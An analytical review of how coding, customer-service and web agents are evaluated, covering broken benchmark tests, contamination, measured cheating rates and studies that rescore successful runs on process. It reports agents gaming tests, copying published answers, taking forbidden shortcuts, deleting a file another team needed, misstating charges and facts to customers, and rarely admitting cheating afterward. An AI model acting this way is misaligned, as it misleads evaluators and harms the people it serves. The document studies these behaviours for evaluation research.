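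OpenAI picked problems to audit that a strong model found hard, so 59.4% isn't the rate for the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the 500, and there may be more among those OpenAI didn't audit. An agent that solved everything except the 82 would score just under 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so most of the apparent room for improvement was in problems that an agent could hardly solve by doing good work.

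An agent can still pass such a problem if it has seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't call for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. Every frontier model OpenAI probed could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. High scores had therefore begun to reflect how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training.

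METR also looked for false fails. Its maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 bug reports, and found only one that was valid. This can be reconciled with OpenAI's result, because OpenAI counted problems whose tests would fail good work, while METR counted good work that had failed. If an agent writes a bad patch for a problem with unfair tests, OpenAI's count includes the problem but METR's doesn't include the patch. METR's sample was also very small and not random. If both results are right, unfair tests do little harm while agents still write bad patches, but do more harm as agents improve.

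OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, a similar but harder benchmark, and then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a pipeline of AI agents supervised by researchers marked 200 of the 731 public tasks as broken, and human engineers marked 249. The company estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation. By then the top pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of the broken tasks had tests too weak to detect an incomplete fix, a fault that the engineers reported more than twice as often as the pipeline did.

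Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, part of a public collection of benchmark results, now carries the label "Flawed".

### How often agents cheat

In most of these cases the agent did nothing wrong and the grader was mistaken. But agents also take shortcuts that the evaluators didn't intend or had forbidden, and government testers have begun to count these shortcuts.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which a model must find a hidden string of text inside a simulated computer system. The institute defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports cheating rates ranging from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, over 475 runs per model. When the testers asked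 the models afterwards whether they had cheated, the models called their conduct wrong less than half the time, so evaluators can't rely on models to report their own cheating.

Those figures include attempts to cheat that didn't raise the model's score. CAISI, the American government's counterpart to the British institute, separated attempts from successes. It searched its older logs with a model-based reviewer and had people confirm each successful case. On SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini had the most successes, passing 5 of 498 tasks with code that satisfied the tests but clearly didn't fix the bug. Most of the other models had none. CAISI found attempts to be much more common than successes across its benchmarks, and it warns that its reviewer may have missed some cases. Weak tests therefore distorted the results for coding agents of that period far more than cheating did, since five tasks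 in 498 move a score by one percentage point, while the gap between passing the tests and satisfying a maintainer is 24 points.

Newer models differ widely in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, gives 20 models the same 25 scenarios and reports the average share of runs in which each model cheated. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8%.

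How often agents cheat depends on how many ways to cheat the task offers and on what the instructions say, so none of these numbers is a general rate. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Gray Swan's figures are useful for comparing models on the same scenarios, but a company can't use them to work out how many of its own agent's passes are false.

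A cheating rate is also a process metric, with its own measurement problems. METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) contains labelled agent transcripts, with 103 unprompted cases of agents trying to bypass or ignore a task's constraints. It also includes 8,229 runs that METR presumed harmless without reading them. METR expects about 6% of those labels to be wrong, which would be roughly 490 runs, several times the number of known cases.

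### What a better outcome grader could catch

One could respond to these audits by building better outcome graders or by concluding that results can't be trusted without the trajectory. The right response depends on whether someone could have found the fault by looking only at the finished work.

| Fault | Visible in the finished work? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand a function name that nobody mentioned | Yes | Rewrite the tests |
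| Tests miss an incomplete fix | Yes | Add tests |
| Patch works but maintainers won't merge it | Yes | Have someone review the patch |
| Agent deletes a file that another team needs | Yes, if the grader looks beyond the target | Compare the wider state |
| Silent agent passes an impossible request | Only in the reply | Check what the agent told the customer |
| Agent copies a published solution | Usually not | Block access, or review the run |
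| Agent causes the required effect by a forbidden route | Often not | Close the route, or review the run |
| Agent processes a return without confirmation | No | Check the conversation |

The largest numbers are in the upper half of the table. The maintainers who reviewed patches for METR showed that work can pass the check and still be poor. They saw only the patches, not how the agents worked, and code quality is a property of the patch. Their verdicts support a fuller definition of the outcome but give no reason to score how the agent worked.

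Process scores don't help with false fails, because an agent whose correct patch was rejected over a function name still fails, however well it worked. Reading trajectories does help evaluators find such faults, and OpenAI's pipeline used records of failed attempts to do this. Critics of process metrics can welcome this use of trajectories, since the agent's score still depends only on its result.

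In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, as Faisal describes it, an agent had to free up space in a shared store and deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. A grader that only measured free space would pass the run. A grader could detect the loss by checking the final state, even though this looks like a failure of conduct. Zhu and colleagues already tell designers in their checklist to compare the parts of the environment that the task should leave alone.

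Improving the answer check cannot reveal whether an agent copied its answer. In Cybench, a set of security puzzles from past competitions, the correct answer is a secret string. CAISI found that GPT-5 had obtained it three times from solutions that competitors had posted online. The string is the same whether the agent solved the puzzle or looked up the answer. The same problem arises when a coding agent copies the fix from a later version of the software. The patch may be excellent, but it is wrong to conclude that the agent could have written it.

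Even here, evaluators don't always need a process score. CAISI now runs its coding tests entirely offline, so agents can't look up a fix. In its security tests, agents have legitimate reasons to install software, so it allows internet access only to certain sites. It also states the rules in the instructions and recommends that evaluators fail runs that break them, using a model judge if necessary. This recommendation is a form of gated success, in which a run succeeds only if it also passes the required process checks.

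Published success rates from official testers already depend on such reviews. The technology writer 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, reports that the British institute's staff examine the runs by hand before publication to check that cheating hasn't affected the results. These scores therefore depend partly on somebody's reading of the trajectories, as well as on outcomes. Some violations become visible only when an auditor compares several runs, so the research group DebugML built Meerkat, a tool that searches large collections of transcripts. With it, the group found widespread cheating on a leading agent benchmark by the developers who had entered their agents.

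This evidence supports one family of process metrics, those that measure constraint adherence. The audits contain almost no evidence that success rates are misleading because they ignore an agent's efficiency or its recovery from errors, and they offer little evidence about communication beyond the case of the silent agent.

Scoring constraint adherence also requires a constraint that the agent could have known about. CAISI reread its instructions and found that it had never told agents not to look up Cybench solutions online. For CVE-Bench, it had made the opposite mistake by banning any search for additional details of the vulnerability, although its staff thought it reasonable to download the software's source code, as a human researcher would. A judge who followed the old wording would have excused an agent that copied an answer and failed one that did ordinary research. CAISI's reviewer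 raised fewer false alarms once it had the rewritten rules.

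## Rescoring studies: successful runs judged again on how they were done

The audits of outcome graders mostly looked for passes that the finished work didn't deserve. In a rescoring study, researchers accept the pass and score the same run again on how the agent worked. They then count how many successful runs fail the second scoring and check whether the models still rank in the same order.

Rescoring studies can report their results in two ways. Suppose an agent succeeds in 80 of 100 runs, but 20 of those 80 fail the process checks. The gated success rate is 60%, the share of all runs that both succeed and pass the checks. The failing share is 25%, the share of successful runs that fail the checks (20/80). Because the failing share leaves out runs in which the agent failed the task, it covers different tasks for models that solve different tasks, while the gated rate still counts every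 run.

### Corrupt successes in customer service

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, applied this design to τ-bench. They ran three models as airline and retail agents: GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3. Each model attempted every task four times. A GPT-5 judge then read the company's policy, the task's expected answer and the full transcript, and gave yes-or-no verdicts on how the agent had worked. Cao and colleagues call the method Procedure-Aware Evaluation. Six of the verdicts count towards gated success:

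- **Policy compliance:** the agent's actions followed the company's rules.
- **Policy faithfulness:** what the agent said about the rules was true.
- **Execution consistency:** the agent's account of its actions matched what it did.
- **Data faithfulness:** the prices, dates and other details it gave matched the tool results.
- **Intent adherence:** the agent respected the customer's stated wishes.
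- **Question fulfilment:** it answered every direct question or explained why it couldn't.

Each verdict is 1 or 0, and so is the benchmark's own verdict, U. Gated success is their product:

U′ = U × I_pc × I_pf × I_ec × I_df × I_intent × I_qf

A single 0 makes the product 0. A run that passes the benchmark but fails the gate is a "corrupt success". The gate leaves out efficiency. It also omits tone, privacy and use of the right account, on which all three models had perfect scores.

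| Model | Tasks | Success | Gated success | Successes that fail a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Retail | 0.79 | 0.58 | 27% |
| Kimi | Retail | 0.61 | 0.27 | 56% |
| Mistral | Retail | 0.68 | 0.16 | 76% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 0.60 | 0.44 | 27% |
| Kimi | Airline | 0.48 | 0.30 | 38% |
| Mistral | Airline | 0.40 | 0.09 | 78% |

Between 27% and 78% of successful runs fail at least one check. In the retail tasks, Mistral has a higher plain success rate than Kimi (0.68 against 0.61) but a lower gated success rate (0.16 against 0.27). The ranking in the airline tasks doesn't change. Consistency falls the most. GPT-5 succeeds in all four attempts at 58% of the retail tasks but passes the gate in all four at only 24%, partly because each attempt is another chance to break a rule.

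Some of the violations are plainly bad, and recognising this doesn't require a contestable theory of good service. Mistral told a customer that an upgrade would cost $69, got his agreement to pay that from his gift card, and charged the card $209. Kimi told a traveller that a flight left at 5 p.m. when the tool had returned 23:00. GPT-5 looked up a customer who claimed to be a Gold member, and the lookup showed a "regular" membership, but it still described the customer as a Gold member when handing the case to a human colleague. All three runs ended with the database in the required state.

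Other runs passed by accident. In one task, a customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel a basic economy ticket, which the airline's policy forbids. Mistral agreed to cancel it and promised a $100 certificate. The simulated customer confirmed and ended the conversation in the same message, so Mistral never got a turn to make the cancellation. The database stayed unchanged, and the run passed.

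### How many flags are wrong

A gate with six checks can wrongly reject a run at any of them. If each check wrongly flags 5% of clean runs, and the mistakes are independent, a clean run passes all six with probability 0.95^6, or about 0.74. The gate then rejects about 26% of clean successes, which is close to GPT-5's failing share of 27%. From that share alone, a reader couldn't tell whether an agent breaks a rule in about a quarter of its successes or never does.

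Cao and colleagues have evidence that their judge does much better than this. They read all 131 airline successes it had flagged and confirmed the flag in 30 of 32 for GPT-5, 34 of 36 for Kimi and 60 of 63 for Mistral (about 94 to 95%). Based on the success rates, roughly 165 other airline successes had no flag. If those were all clean, the gate wrongly rejected 7 of about 172 clean runs, or 4%. With six independent checks, that corresponds to an error rate of about 0.7% per check.

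But they didn't read the unflagged runs, so nobody knows how many violations the judge missed. If it missed many, the true share of corrupt successes is higher than published. Fewer of the 172 runs were then clean, so the 4% is too low.

The review is also a less strict test than the 95% figure suggests. The reviewers knew that the judge had flagged every run they read, and a run with several flags counted as corrupt if just one of them was valid. Cao and colleagues confirmed 89% of a random sample of 150 individual findings. They also compared 238 flags for unnecessary or forbidden actions with the benchmark's list of expected actions. In about 90% of these cases, the agent had done something that wasn't on the list. This is weak confirmation, because an unlisted action may still be allowed.

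Their own best example comes from the family emergency task. GPT-5 correctly refused to cancel or change the ticket, then offered the customer a new flight, which she agreed to book. The simulated customer again ended the conversation in the same message, so GPT-5 had no chance to make the booking, but the judge faulted it for not doing so. If it had made the booking, the benchmark would have failed the run, because the task's author expected an unchanged database. Cao and colleagues blame the environment and call the run arguably the best customer service in the set, but it remains among the corrupt successes. GPT-5 did commit a real but small fault by trying to transfer the customer to a human after she refused.

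In the same task, GPT-5 and Mistral both told the customer that insurance can't be added after booking. The case notes list this as correct for GPT-5 but as a fabricated restriction for Mistral. The reviewers evidently read the policy differently for the two agents, though this doesn't change the count because Mistral's run had other violations. GPT-5's lead is also somewhat suspect because GPT-5 was the judge.

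The retail reversal involves only Kimi and Mistral, so it doesn't depend on the judge's treatment of its own model. The manual review didn't cover the retail tasks, but it is possible to work out how bad the flags would have to be. If the same fraction *f* of both models' flags were false, their corrected rates would be:

Mistral: 0.16 + 0.52*f*

Kimi: 0.27 + 0.34*f*

These are equal when *f* is about 0.61, so about 61% of the flags would have to be false to undo the reversal. In the airline review, 5 or 6% of the flags for these two models were false. Across all retail runs, Mistral also scored below Kimi on five of the six checks, and above it only on answering questions. The reversal is probably real, in the sense that Mistral breaks more of these rules than Kimi.

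It is less clear whether this makes Kimi the better agent. The gate multiplies six verdicts together and treats all violations alike, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge. One Kimi run was flagged for stating a cancellation rule without citing the policy, and this counts as much as taking $209 from a customer who had agreed to $69. Kimi also left out more of the actions that the retail tasks required, 0.67 per run against Mistral's 0.23. The gated score doesn't help a shop weigh an agent that often doesn't finish the job against one that finishes it after giving the customer false information.

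### Lucky passes in coding

Unlike an airline agent, a coding agent usually has no written policy to follow, so its work must be judged against another standard. In *AGENTLENS*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) use other successful runs at the same task. They collected runs by eight models on SWE-bench Verified, all using the OpenHands scaffold, and kept the 47 tasks with at least five passing runs. This left 1,815 runs, of which 1,136 passed.

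A program first labels each step as exploration, implementation, verification or orchestration (mostly bookkeeping). It then merges several passing runs into a branching map of the task. Steps that the runs share become one point on the map, and different solutions become separate branches. The run being scored is never part of its own map. Its quality score, from 0 to 100, is a weighted sum:

q = 0.25 × coverage + 0.25 × coherence + 0.18 × stages + 0.12 × order + 0.10 × alignment + 0.10 × outcome

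Coverage is the share of the best-matching path that the agent took. Coherence is higher when the agent moves from reading to editing to testing, and lower when it backtracks or repeats a failed attempt. The next two terms compare the kinds of work the agent did, and their order, with the map. Alignment measures how closely the agent's individual steps match a path. The outcome term is 100 for a pass and 0 for a failure, which adds ten points to the total score of every passing run.

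Sahoo and colleagues call a passing run "Ideal" if it scores at least 70, "Solid" from 47 up to 70, and a "Lucky Pass" below 47. They found 229 Ideal runs, 785 Solid runs and 122 Lucky Passes. Lucky Passes made up 10.7% of all passing runs, but the share ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1.

Three runs on the same bug in a Python web library all passed, but their scores ranged from 22 to 88. GPT-4o found the faulty line, fixed it, added a test, ran the relevant tests and reviewed its changes, for a score of 88. Claude Opus 4.6 made a targeted edit and stopped after four steps without testing anything, for a score of 33. GPT-4.1 spent 34 steps rereading and searching files and scored 22.

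The name "lucky" fits some of the 122 runs better than others. In 42 of them, the agent kept trying until something worked. In 41, according to the program, it made only a partial fix that the tests were too weak to reject. Another 19 were short and untested, and five wandered. But Sahoo and colleagues themselves call the remaining 15 "divergent but valid". In one of these, the agent reproduced the bug, fixed it and tested the fix, but the run scored badly because its solution differed from those on the map. Without these 15, the lucky share is 9.4%.

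A map with several branches accepts more ways of working than a single reference path, but it still scores a run by its resemblance to the runs used to build the map. The models with the most passing runs also supply most of those runs, which could raise their scores. Sahoo and colleagues tested for this by rebuilding each map without runs from the model being scored. Seven of the eight models lost some points, and the ranking changed little. The rebuilt maps still include runs by closely related models, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 still benefits if the various Claude models work alike.

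The cutoff of 47 comes from a pilot study, where a value of 46.4 on a related score best separated passing runs from failing ones. Sahoo and colleagues rounded this up and applied it to the quality score, even though that score has different components. A lucky pass is therefore roughly a passing run that resembles a failing one. Human engineers checked the labels on individual steps, but not whether the runs in the lowest tier were badly done.

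There are reasons to doubt that they all were. Sahoo and colleagues describe lucky passes as marked by regression cycles, blind retries, missing verification or disordered work. Yet 48% of Ideal runs contain a regression loop, compared with 18% of lucky runs, and blind retries are also slightly more common in Ideal runs. The retries in lucky runs wasted more steps, though, averaging 11.4 compared with 2.7 in Ideal runs. Run length partly explains why loops and retries are less common in lucky runs, because an agent that stops after three or four steps has little time to repeat itself.

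Two of the lucky passes, both on the web library bug, should not be possible as described. According to the case notes, GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a script to reproduce the bug but never edited the source code, and GPT-4.1 made no edit at all. A run that leaves the bug in place should fail SWE-bench's tests, so either the labelling program missed an edit or the outcome verdict is wrong. If the program missed edits, some of the 41 "incomplete" runs may be complete.

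Even a correctly labelled run can be hard to judge. The 19 short, untested passes used about 34,000 tokens each, while the five wandering ones averaged 1.4 million. One of those five used 2.6 million tokens on a one-line fix and took 57 more steps after its tests had passed, which seems hard to defend. But a team whose own system runs the full test suite on every patch might be happy with an agent that made the right edit and stopped without testing it.

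### Scoring only the tasks a model solves

GPT-4o passed 34.9% of its runs, the lowest rate of the eight models, but ranked third by the average quality of its successful runs. Opus 4.6 fell from third by pass rate to sixth by quality.

A comparison of this kind can mislead because each model's average covers only the runs it passed. Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks, three of them easy. A weak agent solves the easy three and scores 80 for quality on each. A strong agent also scores 80 on those three, and it solves five hard tasks less tidily, scoring 60 on each. The strong agent's average is:

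(3 × 80 + 5 × 60) / 8 = 67.5

The stronger agent ranks below the weak agent, though it did just as well on the easy tasks and solved five more. This is a selection effect, because the agents' abilities determine which runs enter the average.

Sahoo and colleagues checked whether this selection explains GPT-4o's rise by comparing the models on the 22 tasks that all eight had solved at least once. The ranking was the same, with GPT-4o still third. This comparison controls for which tasks each model solved, but not for which of its attempts succeeded. If a model solves a task once in five tries, only the try that went well enters its average. A stronger model's average also includes the tries in which it stumbled and recovered.

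Averaging over every attempt, including failures, avoids both problems. GPT-4o then comes fourth, with 52.8 points against 53.5 for Opus 4.6 in third place. Without the ten points for passing, GPT-4o is third again, so selection explains little of its rise. GPT-4o works in a way that resembles successful runs, but it fails about two thirds of the time. Someone who needs bugs fixed would still choose Opus 4.6. Sahoo and colleagues present their score as a supplement to the pass rate.

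The failing shares for Kimi and Mistral have this problem. 76% of Mistral's retail successes are corrupt, against 56% of Kimi's, but these percentages are based on two different sets of successes. The gated rates don't have this problem, since they count every run.

### Separate verdicts in regulated work

A process standard taken from the law might seem harder to dispute than one taken from other agents. *CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 120 customer-service tasks in six regulated fields, including banking, insurance and healthcare, and 53 rule cards based on regulations. For example, an American bank may require written confirmation when a customer reports a payment error by phone, but it must then tell the customer about the requirement and give an address. An agent that omits this information can still file the dispute correctly, and the record will look the same as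 if the agent had provided it.

Yu and colleagues report an outcome verdict and a process verdict side by side. The outcome verdict depends on the final business records. For the process verdict, a program checks things like the order of steps and the agent's permissions, and a model judge checks what the agent told the customer. A run that fails any of these checks fails on process. A run that passes on outcome but fails on process is a "false pass".

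Seven models attempted each task once, making 840 runs. Of these, 582 passed on outcome, but 466 of those failed on process, leaving 116 runs (14% of the total) that passed both. Requiring both also changed how the models ranked. GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash tied on outcome at 77.5%, but GLM passed both tests in 21.7% of runs and DeepSeek in 13.3%. GPT-5.4 passed on outcome in only 64.2% of runs but came second on passing both, at 20.8%. With 120 runs per model, much of this reordering could be chance, and only six of the 21 pairs of models differed significantly.

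Unlike Cao and colleagues, Yu and colleagues estimated how often their judge misses violations. An expert reviewed 120 runs by one model and found violations in 93. The judge missed 10 of these and wrongly rejected 4 of the 27 clean runs. Overall, the judge was slightly more lenient, passing 33 runs to the expert's 27. These figures may overstate the judge's accuracy, because the developers had used the same 120 runs to refine it and only one person supplied the reference labels.

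The same figures help interpret the airline review. The expert agreed with 83 of the judge's 87 rejections (95%), about the rate Cao and colleagues found, yet the judge rejected 15% of the clean runs. Both can be true because most runs contained a violation, so even a careless rejection would usually have been right. When a sample has few good runs, a high confirmation rate is weak evidence of how often a gate wrongly rejects good agents.

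Not all of the rules come from the law, either. One insurance rule, taken from an institution's own workflow, requires the agent to read a policy summary before checking whether the caller has authority to report a claim. Agents broke it in 47 of the 466 false passes. Software engineers reviewed how the regulations were turned into checks, and Yu and colleagues caution that a false pass isn't a finding that anyone broke the law. The agents' policy instructions also may not have included everything in the grading specification, so some failures may reflect what the instructions left unclear.

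A single set of rules can change a score substantially. Normally, the agent drafts a form and the surrounding software submits it once the customer confirms. In a second mode, the agent has a tool to submit the form itself, but the scoring still contains a rule against this. GPT-5.4 passed both tests in 20.8% of runs in the normal mode and 0.8% in the second. When Yu and colleagues rescored the same runs without the checks on how the form was submitted, the second figure rose to 18.3%, and the remaining difference was small enough to be due to chance.

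A bank might reasonably want the prohibition because it prefers software that makes unconfirmed submissions impossible. An agent with the power to submit is then a risk even when it behaves well. The 0.8% figure depends on that judgment about how to build the system, but on its own it looks like a fact about the model.

### Similar success on the web

Chung, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, didn't need a judge. They built ten websites, including a shop and a mail program, whose software records every item an agent opens and every action it completes. Each of the 1,800 tasks has exactly one right target, such as a bag at a certain price from a certain seller. Unlike a pure rescoring study, theirs covers failed runs as well as successful ones. Three small agents had nearly the same success rate:

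| Agent | Success | Found the target | Succeeded once found | Interface actions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fara-7B | 35.7% | 47.3% | 75.0% | 18.9 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 34.4% | 43.3% | 78.6% | 28.3 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 37.1% | 49.2% | 73.9% | 35.0 |

An agent counts as having found the target if the target was the last item it opened before committing to a choice. UI-TARS is better than GUI-Owl at finding the target but worse at finishing the task afterwards. Fara gets a similar result to UI-TARS with about half as many actions.

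The product of the two middle columns is close to the success rate. For Fara, 0.473 × 0.750 is 0.355, and the measured rate is 0.357. The difference comes from runs that succeeded without meeting the definition of finding the target. An agent could do this by opening the right item, looking at another for comparison, and then going back to choose the first.

These scores are easier to justify than calling a run a corrupt success or a lucky pass. They divide the outcome into parts, and people who disagree about what good work is can still accept that an agent usually has to find the right bag before it can buy it. A developer can also use the scores to decide what to train each agent on, which would be different for UI-TARS and GUI-Owl. The selection effect remains, though, because the third column covers only runs in which the agent found the target, and UI-TARS found it more often. If the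 extra runs came from tasks that are harder to finish, UI-TARS may be no worse at finishing than GUI-Owl. Comparing the agents only on tasks where both found the target would help to settle this.

Deciding what counted as success required judgment. Some agents, notably Fara, found the right item but failed to take the last step. Chung and colleagues thought it unfair to penalise this, so they count a run as a success if the agent reached the right item with enough information to act. This is sensible for studying how agents search, but a customer who wanted the order placed would probably consider such a run a failure.

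### Why a new ranking doesn't validate the new score

It is easy to design a check that splits successful runs and reorders the models. In the retail tasks of Cao and colleagues, GPT-5's messages averaged 119 tokens, Mistral's 80 and Kimi's 67. A check that rejected every run whose messages averaged more than 100 tokens would probably reject many of GPT-5's successes and could drop it from first place to last. Someone could present this as a "hidden verbosity problem" that the success rate had missed, but it would not show that GPT-5 is the worst of the three.

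When a process score disagrees with the pass rate, that shows only that the two measure different things. If the checks record real differences, rescoring is good evidence against treating all successful runs as equivalent. It can't show that the process score is the one to trust, because every result depends on a standard the researchers chose before they scored the runs.

Each check needs a separate justification. The $209 charge is a fault because the customer agreed to pay $69, and the missing bank notice is a fault because a regulation requires one. It is harder to justify penalizing an agent for not testing a patch, since the patch may be good. To see whether skipping the test matters, researchers could measure whether maintainers reject untested patches more often, or whether the same agent fails more often on its next task. Sahoo and colleagues propose a similar experiment, which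 would train one model on runs chosen for quality and another on passing runs chosen at random, but they haven't carried it out.

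## Agreement studies: how far raters concur on success and on process

In most of the rescoring studies, a model judge scored the runs, and the researchers who had set it up checked some of its verdicts. In an agreement study, two or more people score the same runs separately, and the researchers count how often the verdicts match. This tests whether a run's score depends on who reads it, which is the narrowest version of the criticism that process scores are subjective.

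### Correcting for chance

Two raters will agree on some runs even if they label them at random. If each calls 90% of runs "compliant" without reading them, they will agree on about 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_a − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_a is the share of runs on which the raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

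*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) reports kappas for 120 runs of τ²-bench's airline and retail tasks. The two raters, Im and a colleague, didn't see the benchmark's verdict or any model's. They gave each run a yes or no on task correctness (whether the agent handled a legitimate request correctly or properly refused an illegitimate one), policy compliance (whether it followed the company's policy), and commitment correctness (whether it changed the database when it should have and left it alone otherwise).

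| Question | Raw agreement | Kappa | Implied chance agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task correctness | 0.842 | 0.686 | 0.50 |
| Policy compliance, first round | 0.650 | 0.317 | 0.49 |
| Policy compliance, redefined | 0.742 | 0.306 | 0.63 |
| Commitment correctness | 0.750 | 0.477 | 0.52 |

The last column comes from solving the kappa formula for chance agreement, p_e = (p_a − κ) / (1 − κ). For task correctness, that is (0.842 − 0.686) / (1 − 0.686), or about 0.50.

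Agreement on policy compliance was so low in the first round that the raters met to narrow the question. They decided that a run was compliant if its final state complied with the policy, even if the agent had made a misstep and corrected it. They then separately rescored all 120 runs. They agreed on 89 runs, up from 78, but kappa fell slightly because both raters chose "compliant" more often, which raised the agreement expected by chance.

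These lopsided labels account for somewhere between three tenths and half of the gap between the kappas for task correctness (0.686) and policy compliance (0.306). If chance agreement on compliance had been 0.50 instead of 0.63, the same raw agreement would have given a kappa of about 0.49, which closes nearly half the gap. Raising chance agreement on task correctness to 0.63 instead would lower its kappa to about 0.58, which closes only three tenths. The rest of the gap exists because the raters disagreed more often about compliance.

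This sensitivity to lopsided labels is called kappa's prevalence problem. Im had planned for it by also reporting Gwet's AC1, which has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement as 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of "yes" labels, so the estimate shrinks as labels become more lopsided. On AC1, redefined policy compliance scores 0.595, much closer to task correctness at 0.685 and above commitment correctness at 0.526, so whether compliance was the hardest question depends on the statistic.

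The counts behind the two statistics are more informative than either statistic. The published figures imply that one rater found a violation in 20 runs, the other found one in 37, and both found one in just 13. AC1 is fairly high because the raters also agreed that 76 runs were clean. That agreement is reassuring about whether a typical label can be trusted, but it doesn't help a company that wants to find the violations, because the raters mostly disagreed about which runs contained them.

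Im's two raters agreed more because the new definition ignores missteps that the agent corrected, which moves a question about process closer to one about the outcome. Both raters worked at the same company. The sampling also took account of where the automatic graders had disagreed, so these runs may be harder to judge than ordinary ones.

### A consistent judge that passed nearly everything

The 120 runs came from a set of 2,160, which Im also scored with three automatic graders. The first was the benchmark's own comparison with the expected result. The second was a model judge, GPT-4.1 mini, which was given the conversation and the tool calls but not the policy or the expected result. The third was a simple rule that checked whether the task called for a change to the database and whether the agent made one.

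When the judge scored the same run twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. It agreed with the benchmark on only 56.2% of runs, mainly because it passed about 96% of all runs, including 929 of the 1,007 that the benchmark failed. With so many passes, the judge and the benchmark would have agreed on about 53% of runs by chance, so their kappa is only about 0.07. The high pass rate also makes the judge's agreement with itself less impressive, because two rounds of scoring with pass rates of about 95% will match about 90% of the time by chance.

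The raters' final labels suggest that the judge was usually the one in error. After weighting the sample to represent all 2,160 runs, Im estimates that the judge matched the human verdict on task correctness 58% of the time, compared with 82% for the benchmark and 77% for the simple rule. Nearly all of the judge's errors were false passes.

In 11 of the labelled runs, the agent made a change that the policy forbade, such as cancelling a booking when it should have refused. These conversations could still end politely. The judge passed all 11, and still passed 10 when given the full transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, passed 6. When the policy was added to its instructions, it rejected all 11 but also rejected 40 of 55 faultless runs. The simple rule caught all 11 without using a model.

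The rule's result was almost guaranteed, because Im counted a run among the 11 only if the agent had changed the database in a task that called for no change, which is what the rule detects. A fairer test is the 53 runs in which the raters thought the agent had made the wrong decision about changing the database. Of these, the benchmark caught 40, the rule 24 and the judge 8. Most of the rule's misses were changes that the task called for but that the agent got wrong or made at the wrong time. Even so, the judge caught only a third as many of these errors as the rule, which ignores the content of the change.

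On policy compliance, the graders' agreement with the human labels ranged from 60% to 67%, below the 69% that a grader would have scored by answering "compliant" every time. This is limited evidence against automatic compliance scores, because the raters had disagreed on 31 of the 120 runs before they settled on a final label, so even a careful grader might have matched those labels poorly. The benchmark and the simple rule were also not meant to measure compliance. The result still matters for interpreting the 95% confirmation rate that Cao and colleagues reported, because their raters checked flagged runs, while Im's raters had to find the violations themselves.

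### When the website blocks the agent

In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe how they built a model-based grader for agents that operate websites. The grader gives each run two scores. The outcome score is a yes-or-no verdict on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. The process score is the fraction of available points the run earns on a list of criteria, each worth a set number of points.

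Outcome and process get separate scores because a website can stop an agent that is working well. Suppose an agent finds the right product but runs into a login wall before it can add it to the cart. With a single score, a rater would have to either credit an agent whose user got nothing or penalise it for something it couldn't control. With two scores, the run fails on outcome and gets full marks on process, provided the agent reported the obstacle clearly. An agent that gives up after one failed attempt, or claims a success it has no evidence for, loses process points.

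In one example, the user wanted to know the price of a window seat on a direct AirAsia flight from Singapore to Langkawi. The agent got 2 of 2 points for searching, 7 of 7 for checking whether direct flights existed, and 1 of 4 for finding the seat price, for a process score of 10/13, or 0.77. If there had been no direct flights, the seat price would not have counted, and the same work would have scored 9/9.

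Process and outcome scores differ often enough to matter. On one set of web tasks, the grader passed 64.9% of runs by an agent built on GPT-5 on process and 48.6% on outcome, so at least 16% of the runs passed on process but failed on outcome. Not all of these agents failed because they were blocked. Rosset and colleagues count a process score of 0.8 or more as a pass, so an agent can lose up to a fifth of the points through its own mistakes and still pass.

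To see how far people agree on the two scores, Rosset and colleagues had outside annotators judge runs by a small web agent, Fara-7B. The annotators saw the criteria but not the grader's scores. Two people had judged 103 of the runs:

| Judgment | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 79.6% | 0.57 |
| Process, as a yes-or-no verdict | 72.8% | 0.45 |
| Process, as points with a cutoff of 0.8 | 68.9% | 0.36 |

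Lopsided labels can't explain this gap, because the implied chance agreement is between 0.50 and 0.53 in every row. Rosset and colleagues conclude that process evaluation is "inherently more subjective".

The direction of the difference is credible, because the grader agreed with the paper's own experts less on process than on outcome with all seven models tried in it. The size of the difference is uncertain. The outside annotators disagreed about 21 outcomes and 28 process verdicts, a difference of only seven runs. By the usual approximation, a kappa based on about 100 runs has a margin of error of roughly ±0.17, which is more than the gap between 0.57 and 0.45.

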